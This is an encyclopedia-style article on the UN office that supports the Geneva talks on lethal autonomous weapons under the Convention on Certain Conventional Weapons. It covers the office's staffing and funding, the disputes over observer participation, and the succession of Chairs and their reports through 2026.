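# The UN secretariat of the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons

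## What are the Geneva talks, and which UN offices staff them?

The Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are United Nations meetings in which states discuss whether and how to regulate weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by a person. This description is rough, since the talks also cover how to characterise such weapons. The meetings began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that prohibits or restricts particular kinds of arms. Since 2017 they have taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts (the Group). The Group's secretariat is the CCW's Implementation Support Unit (ISU), a small office in the Geneva Branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

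### The Convention and its protocols

The CCW opened for signature in New York on 10 April 1981 and entered into force on 2 December 1983, according to a meeting summary by the UN's office in Geneva (UN Geneva, 2009). The states that have joined it are called High Contracting Parties. They numbered 110 in 2009 and 123 at the end of 2016. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) gives the number as 128. As the treaty's depositary, the UN Secretary-General keeps the treaty and records which states have joined.

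The CCW is a framework treaty. Its own articles deal with general matters such as scope, entry into force and review, while the rules on weapons stand in separate protocols. There are five in the CCW's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016):

- Protocol I, on weapons whose fragments escape detection in the body
- Protocol II, on mines, booby-traps and similar devices, which the parties amended in 1996
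- Protocol III, on incendiary weapons
- Protocol IV, on blinding laser weapons
- Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells

A state can belong to the Convention without accepting every protocol. At the end of 2016, Protocol V had 91 parties, 32 fewer than the Convention. A new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it, so states can write rules for a new weapon without reopening the rest of the treaty. They can also write rules before a weapon is known to have been used. As of 2016, the parties knew of no confirmed use of the blinding lasers that Protocol IV covers.

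Cluster munitions are the less encouraging precedent. The 2006 Review Conference assigned the subject to an earlier group of governmental experts, which held five negotiating sessions in 2008 and more in 2009. By August 2009 the group's chairperson had produced a draft protocol, and that November the parties renewed the group's mandate again. Seven years later the CCW still had only five protocols, none of them on cluster munitions, and states that wanted a ban had concluded a separate treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

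### From informal meetings to the Group

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an overview by a Geneva-based digital policy observatory, traces the process from 2013, when the High Contracting Parties asked the chairperson of their annual meeting to convene an informal meeting of experts on LAWS. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The chairpersons wrote the reports under their own responsibility, so states did not have to endorse them.

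The Fifth Review Conference made the talks formal in December 2016. Its first decision set up an "open-ended" Group of Governmental Experts, to meet for ten days in 2017 and report to that year's annual meeting. In UN usage, "open-ended" refers to membership, not duration. The Group existed only as long as its mandate, and its April session could go ahead only if the parties had met the financial conditions by 1 March, with August as a fallback. Digital Watch lists only one session for 2017, from 13 to 17 November. In most later years the Group has met twice, for five days at a time.

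Every High Contracting Party is a member. According to UNODA, the meetings are also open to states outside the treaty, international organisations, civil society and academia. These participants are observers and have no say in decisions. Ten non-party states, including Indonesia, Singapore and Ethiopia, attended the Fifth Review Conference as observers. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the member groups of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also attended as observers, and several of the campaign groups spoke in the general debate alongside governments.

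### Consensus and the Group's mandate

The Group adopts texts by consensus, without a vote, so a single High Contracting Party can block a text by objecting. Under its mandate for 2024 and 2025, as quoted by Digital Watch, the Group was to work out "by consensus" what an instrument on LAWS might contain, "without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be any agreed text, from a binding treaty to a political declaration.

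That last phrase concealed a long disagreement. By 2018 delegations had proposed four options: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, further discussion of how existing law applies, and no further legal measures. A binding instrument might have passed under majority rule. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most states favoured a binding agreement, while countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. Because the Group works by consensus, the reluctant states can limit the text to what they accept. In 2021 the Group could not even agree on how to describe its own discussions, so a summary by the Chair, the diplomat who leads the Group, went into an annex instead.

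One argument for the consensus rule is that a text accepted by all the CCW's parties would bring in the militaries whose conduct matters most. The parties include states that make, stockpile and use the weapons in question as well as states that suffer from them, a balance that UN Geneva described as central to the cluster munitions talks. But the rule also gives the states with those militaries little reason to hurry.

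The Group cannot turn its conclusions into CCW decisions or extend its own mandate. It reports to the High Contracting Parties, who meet every year and, normally every fifth year, hold a Review Conference to examine the whole treaty and set its future work. For example, delegations to the Group agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added one in 2019, and the annual meeting endorsed all eleven that November. The annual meetings and Review Conferences also set the Group's mandate. The 2019 annual meeting extended the Group's work through 2020 and 2021, the Sixth Review Conference extended it to 2022, and the 2023 annual meeting provided for its work in 2024 and 2025.

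The annual meeting that provides this oversight lasted 31 minutes in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring project. Delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the draft report, in which they scheduled two Group sessions for 2026 and the Seventh Review Conference for November of that year.

### The Implementation Support Unit

The ISU is older than the talks on LAWS. The High Contracting Parties created it at their annual meeting on 12 and 13 November 2009 (final report, CCW/MSP/2009/5, paragraphs 34 to 37). They wanted continuity and stability in the professional services that states received, and noted that the growing work on the Convention could also benefit from a stronger Geneva Branch. Cluster munitions dominated that meeting, and the parties scheduled seven separate CCW events for 2010.

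UNODA summarises the unit's tasks as follows:

- to give administrative support to the meetings of the parties to the CCW, Amended Protocol II and Protocol V, and to prepare their documents
- to ease communication among the parties and, on request, with international organisations
- to act as the focal point for information that the parties submit or receive under the Convention and its protocols
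- to support parties, on request, in implementing the CCW
- to help persuade more states to join
- to perform any other duty that the parties to the CCW or its protocols assign to it

The third task includes developing and maintaining the CCW's website and databases as the annual meetings direct. The list does not mention LAWS because the subject reached the CCW only four years later. The unit's work for the Group presumably falls under the first item, with the last covering anything the first does not.

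The head of the ISU reports to the annual meeting on the unit's operation. In 2016, when CCW meetings had money troubles, the Fifth Review Conference told the unit to keep comparing the estimated and actual costs of the previous year's meetings, and to start reporting officially on which states had paid the contributions that fund the unit.

The unit therefore answers both to the High Contracting Parties, which set its tasks and receive its reports, and to the UN, which employs and manages its staff. According to a vacancy notice reposted by the jobs site UN Talent, the head of the ISU reports to the Director of the Geneva Branch and the Deputy.

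### The Geneva Branch and its formal name

The Branch mostly provides the unit with support services. The CCW Implementation Support Unit's *Report of the Implementation Support Unit* (2023) lists financial, logistical and administrative services, and oversight of personnel management to keep the unit within UN rules. The Branch also works with the conference services of the UN Office at Geneva, a separate part of the organisation, so that CCW meetings run efficiently.

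At large conferences, staff titles reflect the division of labour. At the Fifth Review Conference, the Acting Director of the Branch served as Secretary-General, a post unrelated to that of the UN Secretary-General, and the head of the ISU and a colleague served as Secretaries.

The CCW is one of many processes and programmes that the Branch supports. UN Geneva lists the Group alongside the Conference on Disarmament (the permanent negotiating forum in Geneva), the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, the Arms Trade Treaty, work on small arms, a process on threats in space and a training programme for young diplomats. UNODA (2020) explains that the CCW and the Biological Weapons Convention have support units inside UNODA, while the units for cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines are outside it and the Branch works alongside them.

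The Geneva Branch's formal name is the "Conference on Disarmament Secretariat and Conference Support Branch". The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Final report, First Preparatory Meeting of the Third Review Conference* (2026) uses this name for the UNODA branch that the meeting's Secretary came from. The name goes back at least to the United Nations' *Organization of the Office for Disarmament Affairs* (2008), a bulletin in which the Secretary-General divided the office into five branches and placed only this one in Geneva.

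Further details indicate that the two names refer to the same branch. Under the bulletin, the director of the formally named branch is also Deputy Secretary-General of the Conference on Disarmament, and the record of the CCW (2009) meeting lists the holder of that second post as "Director of the Geneva Branch". The bulletin also places the Implementation Support Unit (ISU) for the Biological Weapons Convention in the formally named branch, whereas UNODA's *Implementation Support Unit* page places it in the Geneva Branch. A contact list from UN Geneva gives the e-mail address unoda-geneva beside the formal name. The job notice for the head of the ISU uses "Geneva Branch", while UN Talent's *POLITICAL AFFAIRS OFFICER* notice, for a more junior post in the same unit, uses a version of the formal name.

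UNODA also has a Conventional Arms Branch, but under the bulletin its work centres on small arms, arms transfers and military spending reports rather than the CCW. The United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) divides the work similarly. It lists the General Assembly's resolutions on the CCW and on LAWS under multilateral negotiations, alongside the Conference on Disarmament, rather than under conventional arms.

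### New York, UNIDIR and the General Assembly

The High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, based in New York, heads UNODA, holds the rank of Under-Secretary-General, and reports to the Secretary-General. The ISU reports to the High Representative through the director of the Geneva Branch. The High Representative advises the Secretary-General and speaks for the UN on disarmament in general, and delivered the Secretary-General's message at the 2009 CCW meeting. The Chair and the ISU run the Group's sessions.

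The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is a research body separate from UNODA, although their names are similar and both have staff in Geneva. The *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) shows that UNIDIR has its own director, Board of Trustees and programme of work. Its researchers publish studies and train diplomats. UNIDIR attends CCW meetings as a participant in its own right and has no secretariat role in the Group.

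The General Assembly has opened a second forum on LAWS. In resolution 79/62 of 2 December 2024, it called for two days of informal consultations, which took place at UN headquarters in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. All UN member states could take part fully, whether or not they had joined the CCW, and so could observer states, the Red Cross, other organisations and civil society. UNODA based the programme on a report by the Secretary-General, with sessions on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions. The event's media contact worked in a science and technology unit of UNODA and had a New York telephone number.

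The Assembly presented the consultations as a complement to the Group, meant to support its mandate and take up points it had not yet discussed in detail. The Group's Chair gave a briefing at the opening. The participants had no mandate to negotiate a text. The membership in New York is wider, and the Assembly itself, unlike the Group, can pass resolutions over objections. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on 29 October 2026, which he took as evidence of broad support for international controls. The Group's next mandate was still up to the CCW's own parties, and Ziegler writes that at the Review Conference three weeks later they could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban.

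## What does the secretariat do for the Chair, and what limits it?

The ISU prepares the Group's meetings and documents, advises the Chair on procedure and substance, and helps write the Group's report. It has two professional posts for this and all its other CCW work, and states often pay late. It also has no authority over the states, which have spent days of meeting time disputing who may speak.

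### The work of one year

Diplomats chair the CCW's meetings, and regional groups of states take turns nominating them. The CCW Implementation Support Unit's work on these appointments at the start of 2023 was mostly clerical. The unit reported that it had coordinated with the regional groups over vacant posts, briefed the incoming officeholders on their duties, brought them all together to compare plans, and given them a joint overview of the year's main CCW activities.

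The Group met from 6 to 10 March and from 15 to 19 May, under a Brazilian Chair. About four weeks before each session, according to UNODA, the unit sent the parties an aide-mémoire, a briefing note for delegations. The unit also helped the Chair prepare the provisional agenda and a timetable for each session. UNODA asked states to send their working papers as Word files a week ahead, which left time to format and circulate them. These tasks are clerical too, although a timetable affects substance a little because it sets how many hours each topic gets.

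The unit came closer to substance when it helped the Chair analyse states' proposals. The 2022 annual meeting had told the Group to "intensify the consideration of proposals" and to elaborate possible measures by consensus. The Group received six working papers, one each from Austria, Pakistan, Palestine and Russia, one from seven states including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, and one from fourteen states, most of them Latin American. An analyst comparing such papers has to judge which differences matter and which are only in the wording. At the Chair's request, the unit also compiled the definitions of LAWS that parties had proposed over the years.

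The unit gave the Chair logistical and substantive support for three sets of informal discussions held outside the formal sessions. Parties used these discussions to present their proposals and talk through the topics on the Group's timetable.

It also contributed to a webinar on "meaningful human control", the idea that a person should keep real control over a weapon's use of force. UNODA organised the event with money from the European Union (EU) and held it over lunch on 7 March, the second day of the first session. The speakers came from research and product development. UNODA described the term as central to the Group's discussions and dated its first use in the CCW's talks on LAWS to 2013, but delegations differ on how much of the Group's time the concept deserves. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, records that China, India and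 the United Kingdom wanted the Group to focus on characterisations and definitions, while Mexico asked for more discussion of human control. A secretariat that helps to choose a webinar's subject therefore has a small influence on what delegates think about.

During the sessions, the unit gave the Chair "substantive and procedural guidance" and organised many informal consultations. Afterwards it helped with the final report. Drafting is probably its most delicate task, because the Chair needs every party to accept every sentence. The Chair presents the draft and the Group adopts it, so the text does not show what the unit contributed.

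In the autumn the unit prepared the documents for the annual meeting and the yearly conferences on Amended Protocol II and Protocol V. It helped the annual meeting's chairperson consult states on the next year's officeholders and the Group's mandate for 2024. It also helped with the draft of the General Assembly's yearly resolution on the CCW.

The Group is only one of the unit's responsibilities. The unit also collects and publishes the national reports that parties are supposed to submit each year on how they comply with the Convention. By mid-September 2023 it had received 55, from 43 per cent of the parties. It drafts letters urging other states to join the Convention and helps to run the Sponsorship Programme, which helps delegates attend CCW meetings.

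The work had changed little two years later. The CCW Implementation Support Unit's *Rapport de l'Unité d'appui à l'application* (2025) describes the same help with agendas, working papers and advice during meetings, and four informal consultations that the unit supported at the Chair's request. The unit also briefed sponsored delegates during both of that year's sessions, and the Chair attended the briefings to explain the state of the draft elements.

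### Two posts

In 2023 the unit was "fully staffed" with two temporary posts, one at P-3 and one at P-4. It had the same two posts in September 2025, again for a limited term. The UN's professional grades run from P-1 to P-5. A P-3 post normally requires at least five years of relevant experience and a P-4 post at least seven, so the unit consists of two mid-career officials.

Neither post is administrative. In *Issues related to the Implementation Support Unit* (2023), a statement to that year's annual meeting, the CCW Implementation Support Unit said it had no full-time administrative assistant and asked parties for voluntary contributions towards one. The officials who analyse treaty proposals presumably also handle much of the registration and mailing.

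The Geneva Branch can help at meetings. The unit has two posts, but three of the Branch's officials served as the secretariat of the 2025 annual meeting, according to UNODA's *Final report* (2025).

Hiring more staff would require more money, and the parties set the budget years in advance. The Sixth Review Conference adopted the 2026 budget in December 2021. UNODA's *Estimated Costs Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2025) puts the unit's staff costs for 2026 at US$620,900, about twice the US$299,100 estimated for the Review Conference.

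### Late payments and the Working Capital Fund

The parties pay for the unit and the CCW's meetings through annual contributions, with a set share for each state. The unit's reports for 2023 and 2025 give these figures, here in rounded US dollars:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Billed for the year | 1,362,200 | 1,362,200 |
| Share received by 31 August | 90.5% | 91.4% |
| Still unpaid for the year | 128,758 | 117,469 |
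| Still unpaid from earlier years | 173,935 | 169,049 |
| Working Capital Fund | 227,221 | 407,504 |

The arrears are modest, but they hardly shrank in two years, and late payment causes trouble even when states eventually pay. The CCW Implementation Support Unit's *Overview of financial situation* (2023) reports that about 6 per cent of that year's total was still missing by 31 October. The full funds for the November annual meeting had arrived only in October, although the unit counts payments made less than 90 days before a meeting as late. The year's meetings went ahead because the cost estimates included a 5 per cent contingency. The unit warned that if states paid as late in 2024, it expected to have to cut back one or more end-of-year meetings, but the 2024 annual meeting kept its three days.

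Over the longer run, the CCW had enough money. When the UN closed the accounts for 2018 to 2022, it found that states had overpaid by US$2.1 million, more than it bills them for the CCW in a year and a half. It credited the money to their later invoices. But the unit needs cash early in the year, when many states have not yet paid.

The parties created the Working Capital Fund in 2019 as a reserve, filled by voluntary contributions, to keep the unit running while it waits for the year's dues. Few states gave at first. In the year to October 2023 the only contribution was about US$32,000 from Spain, and the fund stood at 40 per cent of its US$562,800 target. By September 2025 it had reached about 72 per cent. The unit had suggested that states donate some of their credits from the closed accounts, which may explain part of the rise.

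In 2017, its first year, the Group met for only five of the ten days planned. The reason was probably a shortage of funds, apparently caused by unpaid dues, since the Fifth Review Conference had made the first session depend on financial conditions.

### Disputes over who may speak

At the start of a CCW meeting, the parties confirm the rules of procedure, which they take over from earlier Review Conferences. This used to be a formality, but since 2023 Russia has made its consent depend on how other states read Chapter 10, which covers the participation of observers. The Group works under the same rules, so the outcome also matters for the talks on LAWS.

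The secretariat can tell a Chair what the rules are and what earlier meetings did, and it can arrange consultations, but it cannot decide what the rules mean. In practice, the Chair cannot put that question to a vote either. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons*, points out that many international forums settle procedural disputes by majority, whereas the CCW applies its consensus practice to procedure too.

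The annual meeting of November 2023 lost its first day to a dispute over when observers could speak. Russia argued that they should speak only in informal mode, when a meeting has no confirmed rules or adopted agenda. Varella and Acheson (2023), in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*, list 22 states that defended the existing practice, among them the United States, Mexico, Japan and Germany. The meeting's chairperson, an Argentine ambassador, offered several compromises, but Russia accepted none of them, so the whole meeting took place in informal mode. On the last day, observers had to leave the room while the parties discussed the draft report. The parties also negotiated the Group's new mandate behind closed doors, and some of these talks ran late.

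The dispute took up a day of debate and shut observers out of the main decision, but the parties still agreed that week on the mandate under which the Group worked in 2024 and 2025. Varella and Acheson nonetheless conclude that consensus blocked progress, and they want states to move the subject to another forum.

Russia set more detailed conditions in November 2024. It said it would confirm the rules if non-governmental entities, which in its usage seem to include the EU, could attend official plenary meetings, submit papers and make one informal statement each. They would have to speak in a separate segment after states had finished every substantive item, and "only in a nonpoliticized manner". Russia called Chapter 10 very vague and complained that observers had made political statements at earlier meetings.

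Russia explained its position at greater length in September 2026, at the Preparatory Committee for the Seventh Review Conference. In an automatic transcript of that session, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), the Russian delegate says that Chapter 10 gives observer bodies no automatic right to speak in plenary, and that they should keep to their field of expertise and make no accusations against states. The delegate also says that observers abused their position in 2022 and 2023. Russia did not ask to exclude them, and it let the Committee confirm the rules on the understanding that observers would respect these limits.

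Løvold regards the EU as the real target. The EU has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war in Ukraine. All 27 EU members are parties to the CCW and can make the same criticism themselves. The Red Cross and the campaign groups have no such alternative, so a restriction aimed at the EU would hurt them more.

In 2024, some states questioned whether new limits were needed and whether the meeting had the power to impose them. Austria argued that any delegation could already raise a point of order against political statements, and that Chapter 10 was plainly meant to give observers an active part. It added that the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations had been instrumental in creating the CCW and its protocols. Germany doubted that an annual meeting could reinterpret the rules so heavily, which it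 saw as close to amending them. Niger, which has been directly affected by weapons the CCW covers, said it had hoped to discuss substance.

Austria's first argument is strong, because a point of order lets a state object to a particular statement without limiting everyone else in advance. Russia may not have found that enough, since a state can raise a point of order only after the speaker has begun, and the chair decides the matter.

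Fifty-four states signed a working paper on the value of observers, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties*. Most were European or Latin American, and none was African. After several hours of closed consultations, the chairperson announced that the parties could not confirm the rules, and the meeting continued informally for the second year in a row. Delegations rushed through their statements over the remaining two days. The conferences on Amended Protocol II and Protocol V, held earlier that week, had not reached substantive discussion. The argument resumed two years later and disrupted the Seventh Review Conference, Arete News reported on the conference's opening day in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

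### A meeting without a chairperson

In 2025 the unit had trouble earlier in its yearly cycle, because no regional group would supply a chairperson for the annual meeting. It was the turn of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, but its coordinator told the unit on 12 September that it had no candidate. The Western group gave the same answer on 23 September and the Eastern European group on 29 September. The job may have seemed unattractive after two annual meetings in informal mode.

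The unit continued its preparations anyway. On 17 September, it submitted its own annual report for the meeting, which still had nobody to lead it.

On 17 October, less than four weeks before the opening, the Non-Aligned Movement nominated a Ugandan ambassador. The nomination came with a proposal to cut the meeting from three days to one and drop the general debate, though states could still submit papers. The parties approved all this by a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a party objects before a deadline. The meeting took 31 minutes. Varella (2025), in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, notes that the Ugandan chairperson had been nominated on the understanding that the meeting would be short.

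The presidency of the 2026 Review Conference was also hard to fill. The Eastern European group gave up its right to nominate, and the parties turned again to the Non-Aligned Movement, which could not find a candidate. The Western group then put forward Switzerland's disarmament ambassador on 17 June 2026, five months before the conference.

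## Who has run these offices, and which Chairs did they serve?

At least five diplomats have chaired the Group since 2017, and the UN officials who ran its sessions have changed often too. In the table below, a dash marks an unconfirmed name, not a vacant post.

| Year | Chair | Secretary of the Group | Head of the Geneva Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Amandeep Singh Gill, India | — | Anja Kaspersen |
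| 2018 | Amandeep Singh Gill, India | Marco Kalbusch (April), Mélanie Gerber (August) | Anja Kaspersen |
| 2019 | Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, North Macedonia | — | — |
| 2020 | — | — | — |
| 2021 | Marc Pecsteen, Belgium | — | — |
| 2022 | Flávio Soares Damico, Brazil | Heegyun Jung | — |
| 2023 | Flávio Soares Damico, Brazil | Tania Bañuelos Mejía (March) | — |
| 2024 | Robert in den Bosch, Netherlands | — | — |
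| 2025 | Robert in den Bosch, Netherlands | — | — |
| 2026 | Robert in den Bosch, Netherlands | — | Ms. Régimbal (probably; see below) |

Before the Group existed, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France chaired the informal meeting in 2014, and Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the ones in 2015 and 2016.

### The officials

The Secretary of the Group runs the secretariat for one session, so the post can change hands within a year. According to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), Kalbusch, a Senior Political Affairs Officer at UNODA, was Secretary in April, and Gerber assisted him. In August Gerber was Secretary, and Amy Dowler assisted her.

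Neither Secretary in 2018 had a title that mentioned the ISU. Bantan Nugroho headed the unit in November 2017 and served as Secretary of that month's annual meeting, according to the meeting's final report from UNODA. Hine-Wai Loose, a member of the unit, assisted him there.

The next two confirmed Secretaries came from the ISU. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists Jung as a Political Affairs Officer of the unit, and its *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) lists Bañuelos Mejía with the same title. The 2023 report is a draft from early May, between that year's two sessions, so it confirms her as Secretary only for the March session. She was also Secretary of the annual meeting that November. Nora Allgaier of the Geneva Branch was Secretary of the annual meeting in 2025, but that does not establish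 that she was also Secretary of the Group.

Kaspersen was Director of the Geneva Branch in November 2017 and at both sessions of 2018, which she addressed on behalf of the High Representative. Ms. Régimbal was probably head of the Branch in March 2026. She was "Chief of Service" in the Branch that month, and a preparatory meeting of the Convention on Cluster Munitions confirmed her as its Secretary-General. The Branch's Director had the equivalent role at the CCW's annual meeting in 2017. But the Branch also has a deputy, and Régimbal's title could belong to that post. The present head of the ISU is unconfirmed.

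### Choosing a Chair

The High Contracting Parties choose the Chair by consensus, but the procedure has varied. The Fifth Review Conference named Gill in December 2016, in the same decision that set up the Group. A year later, the annual meeting kept him on for 2018 "without prejudice to the principle of geographical rotation", under which CCW posts pass from one regional group to the next.

The Sixth Review Conference closed in December 2021 without naming a Chair for 2022 and left the choice to a written silence procedure. The parties used that procedure to designate Damico on 11 February 2022, 24 days before his first session opened. That November, the annual meeting named him again for 2023.

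The 2023 annual meeting decided that a representative of the Eastern European group would chair the next mandate, according to its final report from UNODA, but it did not name the person. The post went to in den Bosch, whose country belongs to the Western group. The Eastern Europeans presumably had no candidate, as has happened with other CCW posts. The Non-Aligned Movement, for example, gave up its turn to chair the 2023 annual meeting, and the Western group then nominated the Argentine ambassador. In practice, rotation seems to determine which group the parties ask first.

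Chairs keep their national jobs while they serve. Damico was Brazil's special representative to the Conference on Disarmament, and in den Bosch was the Dutch permanent representative there. Gjorgjinski was more junior, a minister counsellor temporarily in charge of his country's mission, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019).

### Gill's panels and Gjorgjinski's questions

Gill ran his first session partly as a seminar. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists panels on technology, military effects, law and ethics, and cross-cutting questions. Delegations also discussed a "food-for-thought paper" that Gill had submitted. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* dates the first draft of the report to Thursday, 16 November, and the second draft and final conclusions to the next day,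 when the session ended.

He kept the panels in 2018. The August speakers included a robotics researcher from the United States Military Academy, an expert from Tata Consultancy Services and another from the Red Cross. Gill also gave delegations a diagram, the "sunrise slide", that set out the points at which people can influence a weapon:

- political direction before development begins
- research and development
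- testing, evaluation and certification
- deployment, training, command and control
- use, including the decision to abort
- assessment after use

This let delegations discuss what people should do at each stage without first defining LAWS, at a time when the Group could not agree whether it needed a definition. Several delegations still referred to these "touchpoints" the following year, under a different Chair.

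Gjorgjinski took a more legal approach. According to the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), delegations asked him at the start of the year for an intergovernmental discussion aimed at an outcome, perhaps in reaction to two years of expert panels. He left the general debate out of the programme and proposed a new agenda item on the challenges LAWS might pose to international humanitarian law. For each topic, he also wrote guiding questions based on that law.

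The questions caused a dispute on the first morning. Digital Watch describes a proposal to remove them so that they would not take time from the substantive discussion. Other delegations resisted. Someone then suggested a footnote explaining that the questions were the Chair's own and did not need consensus. One delegation rejected that too and wanted the questions in a separate paper.

Between the sessions, Gjorgjinski circulated two non-papers, unofficial texts that commit nobody, ahead of informal meetings in May and June. The first arranged possible conclusions under the existing guiding principles, and the second suggested that some of these conclusions might become new principles. He used another non-paper in August, when delegations had only two days to finish the report. Acheson (2019) records in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* that the last meeting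 ran until 03:08 on the Thursday morning. The Group adopted a report, which Acheson found disappointing. Eleven weeks later, Gjorgjinski put the points that were not yet ready for consensus, along with his own views on the way ahead, in a separate summary.

### Pecsteen and Damico

Pecsteen also ended his year with a Chair's summary, which was annexed to the 2021 report. Such a summary records arguments that would otherwise be lost, but it does not commit states to anything.

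Damico began with less time and no agreed agenda. The Group met informally for the last three days of its first session in March 2022, and it did not adopt its agenda or confirm its rules of procedure until 25 July. Damico held informal meetings on six days between the two sessions. The Group probably did much of its work in those meetings, because it moved to its draft report on the second day of the July session.

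The following year he held three informal meetings and had a draft report ready nine days before the second session. It contained detailed paragraphs on limits to targets, training for operators and legal reviews, with blanks for items such as the number of meeting days in 2024. Delegations therefore had a text to work on from the start, unlike in 2017.

In an automatic transcript of the March 2026 session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a Pakistani delegate recalls sitting until one or two in the morning on the last night of the 2023 talks while delegations asked one another "Can you live with it?" The delegate says they had deleted almost everything from the report by the end. This may overstate the loss, since in den Bosch was still borrowing language from the 2023 report three years later. But the account helps explain why delegations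 in 2026 asked for an early draft and a long consultation.

### Three years with in den Bosch

In den Bosch was the first Chair with a three-year mandate, and he used it to keep revising one document, the rolling text. When he briefed states in New York in May 2025, he called it his "best guess" at what a set of elements could look like (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). He and his team planned to update it after every formal session.

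Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists revised sections on 5 and 6 March 2025, while the Group was sitting, and two more versions of the opening section on 3 and 4 September. Delegates could comment on a passage one day and find a new version the next. This pace is hard on small delegations and on those that must consult several ministries at home.

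Delegates from Australia, Brazil, the Philippines and Switzerland served as "Friends of the Chair" and helped him collect views from delegations and capitals. He also consulted states one by one and held separate meetings for observers. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes one held online in January 2026, at which he presented his team's changes to the rolling text. He had briefed states in New York again in October 2025 and invited those not party to the CCW to take part in the Group's remaining sessions.

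In March 2026 he told the Group he would personally see it as a failure if the final report recorded only a good discussion. He also said he would leave recommendations on future work to the Review Conference. Pakistan wanted clear recommendations if there was consensus for them, and his September draft did contain some. Russia asked for a first draft of the report by early June so its ministries could study it before the summer holidays. UNODA's document list shows a new rolling text on 5 June and the draft report on 7 July, about a month later than Russia had wanted.

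An automatic transcript of the Thursday meeting, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows that he controlled the discussion tightly in the last week. The ISU had circulated a revised draft for him that morning. He explained his changes paragraph by paragraph, gave delegations time to read, and then asked for a few main reactions instead of lists of likes and wishes. He had removed one disputed paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall" and he thought "should" might weaken existing obligations. He kept the characterisation of LAWS, which he was still working on, and four linked paragraphs out of the open reading. The four paragraphs went to an informal meeting that evening.

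On the Friday, in den Bosch put the characterisation on a screen and read out how the Group understood it, including what single phrases meant. An oral explanation like this can help a hesitant delegation accept a text, but it is uncertain how much weight it will carry later because it is not part of the agreed wording. Turkey responded to the day's work with a long list of its own understandings. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch then "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device for continuing past a deadline, and called the parties back for 19:30 to finish and adopt the report.

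The Group adopted it that day by consensus. The following week, Austria told the Review Conference's Preparatory Committee that a few delegations had forced deletions and changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute, according to a UN transcript. Three years of preparation had thus not prevented final-night bargaining like that of 2019 and 2023, though this time a substantial text survived it.

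### Turnover and continuity

Frequent changes of Chair have drawbacks, since each Chair has brought a different method and a newcomer may have only weeks to learn the issues, as Damico did in 2022. Rotation also spreads the office among states, which may make it easier for all of them to accept a Chair's drafts. The three-year term suggests that more time helps, but in den Bosch also inherited nearly seven years of discussion and some agreed language, so the length of his term alone cannot explain the result.

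The states provide some continuity. Brazil, which chaired the talks in 2022 and 2023, later supplied one of in den Bosch's Friends of the Chair. National delegates can also stay for years, like the Pakistani delegate who remembered 2023.

The secretariat's role is permanent, but its staff has changed over the years. The four confirmed Secretaries of the Group are four different people, and none of the three officials named in the 2018 report appears in the secretariat of 2022. The ISU's temporary posts may be one reason. Supporting staff have sometimes stayed longer. Sophie Guillermin-Golet assisted the Group in 2022 and 2023 as an Associate Political Affairs Officer, and was in the secretariat of the 2025 annual meeting as a Political Affairs Officer. Izumi Nakamitsu headed UNODA as High Representative in 2017 and still held the post in September 2026, but she was based in New York and responsible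 for all of disarmament.

In den Bosch called himself the "outgoing Chair" that September. His successor for 2027 is unconfirmed.

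## Which reports came out of the talks, and who wrote them?

The Group has adopted seven reports by consensus. Six each cover one year between 2017 and 2023. The seventh, dated 4 September 2026, covers three years of talks and contains the first agreed elements of an instrument on LAWS. Successive Chairs and the ISU have also issued their own papers, which do not commit anyone else.

### Who answers for which document

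A consensus report belongs to the whole Group, even though the Chair drafts it with the ISU's help. It can recommend action to the parties but is not law.

A Chair's paper carries only the Chair's authority, so it can include points on which delegations disagree. Gill attached a summary of the discussion to the 2018 report, and Gjorgjinski issued one after the 2019 report. In den Bosch wrote another on the March 2026 session.

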